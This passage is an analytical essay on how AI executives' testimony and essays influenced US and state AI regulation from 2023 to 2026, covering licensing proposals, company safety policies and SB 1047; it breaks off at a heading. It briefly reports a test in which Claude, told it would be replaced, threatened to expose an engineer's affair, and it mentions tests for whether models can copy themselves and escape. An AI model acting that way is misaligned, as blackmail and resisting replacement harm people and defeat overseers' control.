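# How the essays and testimony of AI company leaders have shaped regulation, 2023 to 2026

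## How an executive's essay can influence law, and how to tell whether it did

Since 2023 the heads of the leading artificial intelligence companies have written and spoken at length about how governments should regulate their products. In the same years lawmakers in the United States and Europe passed the first laws aimed at frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Parts of those laws closely resemble what the executives had asked for. The resemblance doesn't show who influenced whom, because the companies also lobby in private, academics and campaigners have proposed many of the same ideas, and an executive who sees a law coming can endorse it early and seem to have shaped it.

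Three executives come up most often. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, whose chatbot ChatGPT brought the technology to a mass audience in late 2022. Dario Amodei left OpenAI and in 2021 co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta, Facebook's parent company, which released its Llama models with open weights, meaning anyone could download the trained parameters and run them. Altman and Amodei have each asked for new rules at times, while Zuckerberg has mostly argued for lighter ones.

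AI company leaders' texts take four forms, which leave different evidence. A personal essay appears on the author's own site, with no editor or word limit, so a few concrete proposals may be scattered among many pages of prediction. A newspaper article is short and usually makes one request, often while a bill is pending. In sworn testimony, officials ask the questions, and the transcript records which points they took up and which they ignored. A company blueprint is a policy paper that staff write under the company's name. Its language is the closest of the four to that of a bill, and it is often hard to tell how much of it came from the chief executive.

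### How a text reaches the agenda

Long before anyone drafts a law, an essay can influence which problems officials think need action. Political scientists call this agenda-setting and distinguish it from influence over which solution officials adopt. An essay can also frame an issue, which means presenting it so that one cause, danger or remedy seems the natural one to discuss. An official who thinks of AI as a race with China will consider export controls, while one who thinks of it as a threat to office jobs will ask about unemployment insurance.

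In 1984, the political scientist John Kingdon published the best-known account of how attention turns into law. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026), written for the Brookings Institution, summarises it as three streams that run through government more or less independently. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something government should fix. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals. The politics stream consists of elections, interest groups and the public mood. Occasionally the three meet and open a policy window, a short period, often after a shocking event, when officials can adopt a proposal that already exists.

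Kingdon calls people who keep a proposal ready for that moment "policy entrepreneurs", and a chief executive with an essay fits the description well enough. But he also compared them to "surfers waiting for the big wave". Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success* notes that this comparison suggests their surroundings matter more than anything they do. An essay that appears a month before a law may not have influenced it, since the same circumstances may have led to both.

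Getting an issue onto the agenda is also not enough to change the law. Signé describes a later version of the theory, by Herweg and colleagues, that has two windows. The first produces a proposal, and in the second the proposal has to get past vetoes, party leaders and vote counts. An executive could strongly influence the proposal in the first window and still see it fail in the second.

Kingdon also distinguished between visible and hidden participants. According to SuperSummary's outline of the book, the visible group (the president, prominent members of Congress, the media) affects the agenda, while the hidden group (academics, career officials, congressional staff) affects the policy alternatives. A famous executive who testifies belongs to the visible group, while the policy staff the same company sends to meet committee aides are more like the hidden one. If Kingdon is right, the executive's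 essay should affect what officials worry about, and the clauses of the law should come from little-known people.

Technology companies may fit the model less neatly. Khanal and colleagues, whose work Signé reviews, call them "super policy entrepreneurs" because they work on all three streams at once: they promote some problems over others, offer their own platforms as the solution, and pay for lobbying and research. On that view, an essay is one part of a larger campaign and shouldn't get sole credit for the result. The public also has some influence. Schiff, also in Signé's review, found in 2024 that attention to AI on social media precedes attention in Congress, but only when people discuss AI's economic side, not its ethics.

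### Why officials lean on company experts

Most people who have trained a frontier model work for the companies that sell these models. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, cites the argument that existing agencies lack the legal authority, expertise and resources to regulate new technologies comprehensively, which is one reason they turn to industry experts for guidance. Similarly, in Nolan McCarty's formal model in *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry*, a legislature decides whether to give an agency power over an industry, but the firm knows what each policy would do, and the agency can learn this only by monitoring how the firm regulates itself. If that model describes AI at all well, the companies' voluntary safety policies are an obvious place to look for the content of later laws.

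Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, looked for this kind of dependence in about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Altman testified at the first and Amodei at the second. Leach coded the transcripts and found three ideas that industry witnesses put forward and senators repeated: that AI's benefits will be enormous, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies build it in line with American values. Senators tended to leave out the witnesses' qualifications. Altman told the first hearing that OpenAI's tools might one day help with climate change and curing cancer, but said current systems could not yet do so. At the second, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

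That is suggestive, but the order in which people spoke doesn't always support the argument. To illustrate the idea of inevitability, Leach quotes William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia, who told senators that the AI genie was already out of the bottle, and then Senator Cory Booker, who used the same image. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker wasn't echoing Dally's testimony, and the phrase is so common that he could have picked it up anywhere.

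### What counts as regulatory capture

Critics who see a company's wishes in a law often call it regulatory capture, meaning that an industry has bent regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Much of the modern argument starts with *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), in which the economist George Stigler claimed that as a rule an industry acquires its own regulation, which then works mainly for its benefit. (Stigler didn't use the phrase "regulatory capture" there, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.) Industries would like to use the state's power to coerce people. Stigler thought they would usually rather control the entry of rivals than receive a cash subsidy, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it, while a licence keeps them out. This reasoning helps explain why critics cite Stigler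 when a large AI company asks for licences.

One of Stigler's cases shows what good evidence of an industry's influence can look like. By the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks, which were taking short-haul freight from the railroads. Concern for the road surface can't explain why Texas and Louisiana capped the payload at 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railroad stations, but at 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one and so did not compete with the railroad.

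Economists have tested the theory on electricity prices, among other things, but it is too broad as a general rule. Cass Sunstein, who ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations from 2009 to 2012, called it false in ProMarket, the magazine of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. For example, regulators issued the 2014 rule requiring rear-view cameras in new vehicles even though carmakers strenuously opposed it. In Sunstein's experience, regulators' beliefs about whether a rule will do good nearly always matter, so research should focus on where those beliefs come from.

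Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object less to the idea of capture than to the evidence people accept for it. Stigler had proposed to infer the purpose of a regulation from its effects. The trouble, which Carpenter and Moss take from the economist Roger Noll, is that every regulation moves money around, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. Their own definition requires that regulation move consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and toward the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". To claim capture, a writer must do three things:

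- give an account of the public interest that is specific enough for someone to show it wrong;
- show that policy shifted away from that interest and toward the industry's;
- show that the industry meant to cause the shift, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

This standard is hard to meet. The closest American case Carpenter and Moss can find is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which admitted no new trunk airlines between its creation in 1938 and Stigler's article, and even there they consider the third part unproven. In 1892 the railroad lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, because the new commission could be made useful to the railroads. Scholars have long quoted his letter as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss reply that it proves only that one interested observer predicted capture.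 Likewise, a chief executive's essay is good evidence of what the company wanted, but it does little to show whether the company got it.

The public interest is the hardest of these to define. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests measuring it by the statutes Congress has passed, so that capture means policy that serves the industry over the statute's purpose. That works for an agency enforcing an old law but works badly for AI, where the question is often whether the companies shaped the statute in the first place.

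Capture also varies in strength. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when the public still gains something from the regulation, and strong when the public would be better off with no regulation or a complete replacement. Capture can lead to fewer rules as easily as to more. Carpenter and Moss use the term corrosive capture for cases where firms get regulation weakened. One of their examples is preemption, in which federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. From the 1990s, federal bank regulators used it to keep state mortgage laws from applying to national banks. So a company that asks for lighter rules deserves the same scrutiny as one that asks for licences. Dickinson treats the risk of capture as a reason to write few new technology laws, but Carpenter and Moss warn against taking that step. It may be better to fix a captured rule than to repeal it.

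Regulatory capture usually works through money and jobs, such as campaign contributions or an official's hope for a better-paid post in the industry. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, describes how it can also work through shared ideas. Kwak argues that regulators more readily adopt the positions of people they see as their own kind, as higher in status or as part of their social circle, whatever the merits. Kwak recounts a 2010 visit by staff of the new federal consumer finance bureau to a large financial institution, where an executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. The person replied, "No, I'm one of you," but worked for the agency that regulated the institution.

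For a celebrated founder, status is probably the most likely of these channels. Kwak concedes that it will usually be impossible to prove that such influence decided an outcome, since there are always several explanations for why a person believes something. Carpenter and Moss still ask for the same proof as in any other case. Essays make the attempt to persuade easier to prove because they are public, signed and dated, but a researcher must still establish the effect and the harm.

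### The tracing test

Influence and regulatory capture need separate proof, because an essay can change a law for the better, and a law can favour the big companies even if no one in government has read what their executives wrote. The tracing test consists of five questions and deals only with influence.

1. Which came first? The text has to come before the proposal, and not just before the final vote.
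2. Does distinctive content match? Two documents that both call for "safety" have nothing much in common. An unusual number or exemption is another matter, as with the Texas truck limits.
3. Did officials name the text?
4. Would another cause suffice? Candidates include an earlier bill, a foreign law, a public scandal, or the company's own lobbyists.
5. Did the result last? A rule that the next administration cancels may still owe its existence to an essay, so this question measures the size of the influence more than its presence.

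The tracing test is meant to establish whether officials would have done the same thing if the executive had published nothing. That question is narrower than where an idea originated. According to SuperSummary, Kingdon rejected tracing initiatives to their origins as futile because ideas come from many sources and the search never ends, which is a fair objection to the broader question.

In a hypothetical case, the chief executive of a company called Halden AI publishes an essay in March that calls on the state to make developers report serious accidents within ten days. In June, a state senator introduces a bill with exactly this requirement, and newspapers call it the Halden bill. Many commentators would take the timing and the matching ten-day deadline as enough evidence that the essay influenced the bill.

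Then a reporter obtains a draft of the bill dated the previous November. A university law clinic wrote it for the senator and took the ten-day deadline from the state's rules on chemical spills. The senator's office sent copies to several companies for comment, including Halden. The deadline in both the bill and the essay therefore came from the draft. The chief executive had read about the deadline before proposing it, so any influence ran from the senator's office to the company.

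In a variation of this example, the November draft covers every developer, but the June bill exempts those that spend less than $40 million a year on computing, and the March essay is the first public mention of that figure. The exemption was added between November and June, and the essay could be its source. The source could also be a January letter from Halden's lobbyists, in which case the company shaped the clause and the essay only repeated it. Either way, the evidence supports only the claim that the company probably won an exemption, which is much narrower than the claim that the essay led to the law.

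Most of the evidence in that example came from drafting history, which is usually the best evidence available. Dated versions of a bill, committee amendments and comment letters show when a clause appeared and sometimes who asked for it. Distinctive wording is also strong evidence because it can show where a clause came from, provided nobody else was using the same wording earlier.

Officials' own statements are also strong evidence when read with care. A sponsor who says a particular essay prompted a bill is probably telling the truth, though politicians also cite famous people to lend weight to things they already planned to do. Silence is weaker evidence that an essay had no influence, because a legislator who took a clause from a company has good reason not to say so.

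Timing alone is weak evidence that an essay influenced a law, because executives choose when to publish. An essay that comes out three weeks before a vote may have been timed for the vote. Press attention is even weaker evidence. Reporters cover Altman and Zuckerberg because they are famous, and heavy coverage of an essay doesn't show that anyone changed a bill in response. The fact that a company gained from a law is also little evidence that its executive's essay influenced it. Carpenter and Moss compare this sort of reasoning to a murder inquiry that looks only at motive, which makes every death suspicious.

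## Sam Altman's 2023 Senate testimony and the proposal to license AI models

On May 16, 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Sam Altman asked Congress to create an agency that would license the most powerful AI models. He was testifying at the first of the Senate Judiciary subcommittee's six hearings on AI, alongside Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor known for challenging the AI industry's claims. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, said he couldn't recall large companies coming before senators to "plead with us to regulate them".

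### What Altman asked for

Altman made a stronger request in his opening statement than in his prepared text. In the prepared text, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) suggested that the government consider "licensing or registration requirements" for models above a threshold of capability. Registration could mean little more than telling the government that a model exists, so this wording allowed something much weaker than a licence. In his opening statement, he left out registration and spoke of "licensing and testing requirements", according to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

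He was most specific when Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses which two or three reforms they would make if they were "queen or king for a day". Altman named three:

- a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away;
- safety standards, including tests a model must pass before release, such as whether it can copy itself and escape onto other computers;
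- audits by independent experts, so that neither the company nor the agency would be the only judge.

Kennedy then asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer such rules. "I love my current job," Altman replied, and offered to recommend other people.

Other senators pressed Altman on how licensing would work. Lindsey Graham pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence from a federal commission. Altman agreed that AI tools should need a licence too, and that the licensing agency should be able to put a company out of business by revoking it. Jon Ossoff asked how a law could define the models it covered. Altman said the easiest way would be a compute threshold, which would cover models built using more than a set amount of calculation. He would have preferred to define them by what they can do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological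 agents, but he admitted that this was harder.

Altman also told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted the licence for models approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), not for what models could do in 2023. AGI roughly means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

Six days later, he and two other OpenAI co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, extended the idea to even more capable systems in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They thought the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with power to inspect AI systems, require audits and restrict deployment. It could find projects to inspect partly by tracking computing power and energy use. They also raised the possibility that the leading developers might agree to limit how much AI's capabilities grow each year, an early version of what AI companies later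 called pacing.

The same essay opposed "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits" for models below a significant capability threshold, and described the risks of existing systems as comparable to those of other internet technologies. On those terms, OpenAI wouldn't have needed a licence for anything it was selling in 2023.

### Would licences protect the companies already in the lead?

Several people at the May hearing worried that they would, including some who wanted an agency. Marcus had asked for a safety review like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives new drugs. He nevertheless warned of regulatory capture through burdens so heavy that "only the big players can do it". Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, said that rules can "enable the big guys to get bigger". Josh Hawley, its senior Republican, thought agencies "usually get captured by the interests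 that they're supposed to regulate" and proposed letting people sue AI companies instead. (Altman seemed puzzled by this and asked whether people couldn't sue already.)

When Senator Peter Welch asked about the perils of a new agency, Altman said that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, and that the government should avoid burdens that "a company like us could handle but a smaller one couldn't". He had told Senator Jon Ossoff much the same about start-ups, open-source projects and independent researchers.

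That answer works reasonably well for small companies that stay small. It works much less well for a company trying to catch up with OpenAI, which would cross the threshold just as it became a serious rival and would then need permission to continue. Stigler's theory of regulation is about this kind of control over entry. Altman had also told Ossoff that a compute threshold might have to come down as algorithms became more efficient. A lower threshold would cover models that are cheaper to train, and probably smaller companies.

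Senator Cory Booker asked whether it was dangerous for so few companies to control the technology. Altman saw "benefits and danger", and said one benefit was that the government would have fewer developers to watch closely. He may well be right about that, but the view also suits his company's interests as a market leader.

IBM's position weakens the suspicion that big companies simply wanted licensing. Montgomery favoured rules for particular uses of AI, such as in elections, over rules for the technology itself. When Graham asked if there should be a new agency, she said "I don't think so", although she later softened this in reply to Booker. But IBM sold AI to other businesses and wasn't competing with ChatGPT, so rules on consumer uses would have cost IBM less than OpenAI. Both companies' proposals suited their own business reasonably well.

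### Amodei asked for mandatory tests

Dario Amodei testified to the same subcommittee on 25 July. His *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) proposed that new models should have to pass "a rigorous battery of safety tests" before release, with further tests at regular points during training. He suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an existing federal agency that specialises in measurement, oversee this, and he requested neither a licence nor a new agency. In his spoken testimony, published by Tech Policy Press as *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), he added that third parties and the government's own national security experts should do some of the testing.

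Amodei's tests would work much like a licence in practice, because if a company can't release a model until it passes, the government can still block the model. The main difference is that Altman's agency could also shut down a developer's whole effort, while Amodei's tests would apply to one model at a time. Amodei's version was potentially broader. He wrote that Congress could mandate the tests "for all models", though elsewhere he referred to "new and more powerful models", so he may not have meant "all" literally. He conceded that strict standards might cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development", and that this might be necessary.

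Amodei's main concern was biological weapons. Anthropic had spent six months studying the risk with biosecurity experts, and he reported that current models could supply some of the hard-to-find steps in causing biological harm, though incompletely and unreliably. He extrapolated that there was a substantial risk of models supplying all of these steps within two to three years. He only outlined the study and offered senators private briefings, so the testimony alone did not contain enough detail to check his extrapolation.

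The official record of the July hearing, another volume of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), shows that Blumenthal had read Amodei's written testimony closely. Before Amodei spoke, the senator attributed the speed of AI progress to "the quantity of chips, the speed of chips, the effectiveness of algorithms", the same three factors Amodei had listed, in the same order. It's hard to find a clearer case of an official adopting an executive's explanation, although an explanation of why AI is moving fast isn't yet a proposal for a law.

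### From the hearings to the executive order

By then the White House had acted without Congress. On 21 July 2023 it announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Among other things, they promised to test new models before release, with some help from outside experts, and to publish the models' limitations. The promises applied only to models more powerful than any already on the market. At the July hearing, Blumenthal thanked the president but called the commitments "unspecific and unenforceable". Amodei, whose company had signed them, wanted legislation to go further.

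Blumenthal also said he had "come to the conclusion that we need some kind of regulatory agency", and he listed a licensing regime first among possible rules. The law firm Pillsbury named Durbin, Graham, Welch and Booker as supporters of a federal AI agency at the May hearing. *The Future is Here* (2023), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, described "bipartisan unanimity" at the July hearing.

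In September, Blumenthal and Hawley published a one-page framework for an AI law. An independent oversight body would license companies that developed advanced general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a company would have to test models before deployment and report harmful incidents. The framework also included Hawley's plan to let people sue, and conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff to guard against capture. The two senators went well beyond Altman by naming GPT-4, since he had wanted to leave existing models alone. Congress never passed the framework.

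President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 did not require AI developers to get a licence. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. Developers had to tell the government when they were training a model with more than 10^26 calculations, how they protected it from theft, and what their safety tests had found. By most estimates, every model then on sale fell below that threshold. The order also directed NIST to write guidelines for testing, but gave no official the power to stop a release.

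| | Licence | Tests before release | Outside checks | Models covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, May 2023 | Yes, from a new agency | Required | Independent audits | Above a capability threshold |
| Amodei, July 2023 | No | Required | Third parties and government experts | New models, possibly all |
| White House commitments, July 2023 | No | Promised | Some outside experts | More powerful than any on the market |
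| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, September 2023 | Yes, from an independent body | Condition of the licence | Audits by that body | GPT-4 and similar; high-risk uses |
| Executive order, October 2023 | No | Developers report results | NIST guidelines | Above 10^26 calculations |

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Republicans had promised this in their 2024 platform, arguing that the order hindered innovation. The revocation ended the reporting requirement, and a rule the Commerce Department had proposed to make the reports quarterly never took effect. Some testing continued under agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic had made in 2024 to give a new institute inside NIST access to their models before release. The Trump administration renamed the institute but kept it.

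### Altman's change of position

On 8 May 2025, almost two years after he proposed licensing AI models, Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee (2025). Its chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how harmful it would be for the United States to follow Europe in adopting a heavy-handed system of prior government approval for AI. Altman said it would be disastrous. He preferred a single light-touch federal framework to separate rules in each state.

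This is hard to reconcile with what he told Kennedy in 2023, when he wanted "specific tests that a model has to pass before it can be deployed", which on any ordinary reading is prior approval. OpenAI doesn't seem to have explained the change publicly, though it set out a newer position in a policy blueprint in June 2026.

Altman could say in his defence that Cruz had asked about a heavy-handed system for AI in general, while the 2023 proposal covered only the most capable future models. He had also raised the worry behind his 2025 answer before. When Welch asked about the perils of an agency in 2023, the first one Altman named was that America might slow its own industry and let China move ahead. So in 2025 he may have given more weight to a concern he already had.

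But the government's position had also changed. By May 2025 the White House had cancelled even a reporting requirement, and a request for licences would have failed. If Altman was adjusting to that change, officials were by then influencing him.

### Leach's study of the hearings

Leach believes senators absorbed the executives' way of thinking even where they rejected particular proposals. Leach's study of the six hearings found senators repeating three of the industry's ideas. Leach sorted the 21 witnesses by affiliation, then used thematic analysis, coding statements of one to six lines and grouping them into recurring themes.

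The claim that witnesses "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry" depends a lot on how one counts. Leach counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants in the text, but the appendix lists 21 people. Eight of those belong only to the technology industry, including three who ran small companies and testified about election deepfakes. Another three combine industry with academia or ethics research, and two are former insiders, so the industry total is between eight and thirteen. The higher figure includes Marcus and William Saunders, neither of whom was there to speak for the companies. Saunders had left OpenAI and appeared at a hearing on insiders' perspectives.

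Leach worked alone and mentions no second coder, so it's unclear whether another reader would have found the same three themes. Leach also set out to look for framings that favour the industry, and illustrates them with selected quotations without saying how often each framing occurred or how often senators pushed back. At least six senators did push back in May 2023, saying that Congress had failed to regulate social media and mustn't repeat the mistake. Altman told them the comparison was tempting but wrong, because "this is not social media". Blumenthal and Hawley were still making the comparison in July.

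Leach never discusses the licensing proposal, which is a bigger problem for the argument. The study concludes that neither Altman nor Blumenthal would consider regulation that slowed AI development or limited the companies' power. Yet Altman had asked for an agency that could shut developers down, and Blumenthal had put licensing at the top of his list. Readers may doubt that Altman meant it, especially after 2025, but the proposal was central to the first hearing. The study is more convincing about how senators came to talk about AI's benefits than about which rules they were willing to consider.

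### What the tracing test shows

In his opening statement in May 2023, before any witness had spoken, Blumenthal said he wanted companies to test their systems, disclose known risks and give independent researchers access, so he didn't get those ideas from Altman's testimony that day. He didn't mention a licence or an agency. Even at the end of the hearing he sounded doubtful about a new agency, warning that companies would "run circles around" it if it lacked money and scientific expertise. Ten weeks later he supported both licensing and a new agency, and introduced his list of proposals with the words "building on our previous hearing".

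This makes it fairly likely that the hearing changed Blumenthal's mind about licensing, but it is less certain how much Altman contributed. Marcus argued more forcefully for an agency at the same hearing, calling for one at Cabinet level. Welch said he had introduced a bill for a digital commission the year before. Everyone in the room was familiar with licences for nuclear plants and FDA review of new drugs, so someone would probably have suggested licensing AI without Altman. Blumenthal had also talked to Altman privately, and what they said isn't in the transcript.

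Altman, unlike Marcus, could offer the consent of the company with the most to lose. After Altman endorsed a licence and an agency, IBM's reluctance looked odd, and Graham told IBM's Montgomery he didn't understand how she could think an agency unnecessary. The September 2023 framework then repeated the main parts of Altman's answer to Kennedy: a licence, tests before deployment and audits. None is distinctive enough to prove he was the source, and the senators ignored the exemption he cared about most.

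Blumenthal did directly credit witnesses for a different bill, which he and Hawley had introduced to deny AI companies the protection of Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what users post. He said they introduced it "based on that feedback" from the hearings. But he also said he had wanted to abolish Section 230 for about 15 years, so the witnesses were at most part of the reason.

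The link to the executive order is weaker. Altman had mentioned a compute threshold, but as his second choice and without giving a figure. Like OpenAI's essay, the order focused on future models and spared existing ones, but so did the voluntary commitments that seven companies had accepted in July. The White House also had its own access to OpenAI, which, according to Altman's written testimony, had discussed AI with the president and vice president in May, before the hearing.

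As for whether the result lasted, the licence never got beyond a one-page framework, and the reporting rule survived for less than fifteen months.

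## How company safety policies became transparency laws

While the licensing proposal stalled in Congress, AI companies wrote their own safety rules, parts of which later became state law. Anthropic published the first set, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023, eight weeks after Amodei's Senate testimony. By the end of 2026, California, New York and Illinois had each enacted a transparency law. These laws require frontier developers to report serious incidents and publish a safety framework, but do not let the state block a model. The framework sets out the dangers a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

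### Where the Responsible Scaling Policy came from

Anthropic (2023) described the policy as "technical and organizational protocols" for managing the risks of more capable AI. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. A chess program belongs at level 1. Anthropic put Claude 2 at level 2, which covers models that show early signs of danger, such as giving bioweapons information that is too unreliable to be useful. A level 3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or could act on its own to some degree.

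Anthropic promised to test for the next level's dangers every three months and whenever the effective computing power behind a model grew fourfold. If a test found those dangers, training would stop until the next level's safeguards were ready. Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their release, whenever its safety procedures fell behind. Nobody outside the company could enforce that promise, and the board could change it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a panel with no financial stake in Anthropic.

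In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, delivered at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Amodei said he had spent 10–20% of his time for three months on Anthropic's safety policy, writing several drafts from scratch and devising the safety levels. But he credited the basic idea to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that the researcher Paul Christiano founded.

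ARC's idea had already reached California's legislature by another route. About six days before Anthropic published its policy, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, released SB 294, an outline of an AI safety law, for comment. According to his office's press release, *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, AI companies would have to "practice responsible scaling" by testing their most advanced models and telling the state how they would respond to any dangers. Wiener's office had consulted ARC, and Christiano endorsed the outline in the press release, so the senator and Anthropic had a common source.

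At Bletchley, Amodei called such policies a "prototype" for regulation. He hoped governments would combine the best parts of several companies' policies into "testing and auditing regimes with accountability and oversight", and didn't want Anthropic's version "literally written into laws". The British government already supported the idea, which it called "responsible capability scaling", and Anthropic welcomed that support in a reply with the same title. Anthropic also promoted its policy in Washington, where its co-founder Jared Kaplan described it in a written submission to senators.

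### How "frontier" and safety frameworks spread

In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum. The same month, researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies published a paper on "frontier AI regulation", and by September Britain had a Frontier AI Taskforce. Although the word "frontier" was never used only by the companies, they helped to define it. The law firm Akin's *California Senate Bill 294* notes that Wiener's outline applied to frontier models without saying what they were. It offers the Forum's definition, which covers models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones and so, read literally, excludes every model already on sale.

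California's later bills replaced this changing standard with a fixed threshold of 10^26 calculations in training, the same as in President Biden's executive order. Companies can therefore know whether the law covers them, but as computing gets cheaper, the law will also cover models that are well behind the best. The word still steers discussion toward the most powerful models and away from cheaper software, such as programs that screen job applicants.

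In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks within limits they had set. OpenAI had published its framework the previous December, and Google DeepMind released one days before the summit. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted four more signatories and twelve companies with published policies. METR, formerly ARC's evaluation team, had advised Anthropic on the first such policy.

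The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest model rules to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", rather than to "frontier" models. By default, these are models trained with more than 10^25 calculations. A code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a way to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter must write a safety framework and show it to the EU's AI Office. Companies can choose not to sign, but they must still meet the Act's requirements. The code's third draft was already similar enough to existing company policies that METR could combine them in a sample framework for a hypothetical company, using mainly the draft and secondarily the policies' common elements.

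### SB 1047 and the companies' letters

Wiener's first full bill, SB 1047 of February 2024, would have done much more than require transparency. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024) describes the bill as it stood that spring. Before using more than 10^26 calculations to train a model, a developer would have to determine whether it could rule out dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon, and if it could, certify this under penalty of perjury. A developer that couldn't rule them out would need safeguards, including a way to shut the model down, and couldn't release the model while an unreasonable risk remained. A new Frontier Model Division would review the certificates. Wiener told reporters that the bill drew heavily on Biden's executive order, according to KQED's *California Lawmakers Take On AI Regulation With a Host of Bills*.

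In July 2024 Anthropic wrote that it would support the bill if Wiener amended it. It objected to the state enforcing safety standards before any harm occurred, and preferred to hold companies responsible afterwards if poor precautions contributed to a catastrophe. It also wanted Wiener to drop the new division. On 15 August Wiener removed the division and the perjury clause and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred. He said publicly that he had accepted several but not all of Anthropic's proposals.

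Six days later Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that he wasn't certain. The same day OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, sent Wiener a letter opposing it. Kwon argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should handle risks to national security. Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Fortune (2024) reported that "vocal pushback from Silicon Valley" had brought the bill national attention.

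Even after the amendments, California's SB 1047 was much stricter than anything the state has passed since. It kept the shutdown requirement and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. It would have required developers to get an independent audit every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation.

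Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in high-risk settings. Business groups had also made the point about smaller models. OpenAI got the veto it wanted, but in the message Newsom expressly disagreed with one of Kwon's main arguments, that California had no role in regulating risks to national security.

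### Amodei's article and the ten-year ban

In May 2025, while experts were preparing a report that Newsom had commissioned after his veto, the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The ban was a short provision in a large tax and spending bill. The Senate's version tied the ban to federal money for broadband.

Amodei attacked the ban in the *New York Times* on 5 June. He described a test in which Claude, on learning that engineers planned to replace it, threatened to reveal one engineer's affair. He argued that AI was changing too fast for a ten-year ban and proposed that Congress require frontier developers to publish how they test their models and reduce the risks. Under his proposal, states could pass similarly narrow laws in the meantime, which the federal standard could later displace. Amodei therefore accepted preemption in principle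 but objected to banning state laws without a federal standard to replace them.

On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban. The margin makes the opposition look more united than it had been, because even Ted Cruz, the ban's main champion in the Senate, voted for removal once he had clearly lost. He lost mainly because Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had backed out of a compromise with him the night before. The compromise would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted some laws on child safety and on the use of artists' voices and likenesses, but Blackburn decided it would still let technology companies exploit children and artists. Tennessee had passed a law against AI imitations of musicians in 2024.

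Forty state attorneys general, from both parties, had written to Congress against the ban in mid-May, almost three weeks before Amodei's article. About 260 state legislators did the same on 3 June, and seventeen Republican governors followed on 27 June. Child-safety groups such as Common Sense Media also campaigned against the ban. These opponents could pressure Republican senators in a way that Amodei couldn't, and Blackburn's reasons were the same as theirs. His article showed that a leading AI company was willing to accept state laws, which must have weakened the case for the ban a little. But the ban would very probably have failed without the article, and Congress didn't take up his alternative that year.

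### The expert report and SB 53

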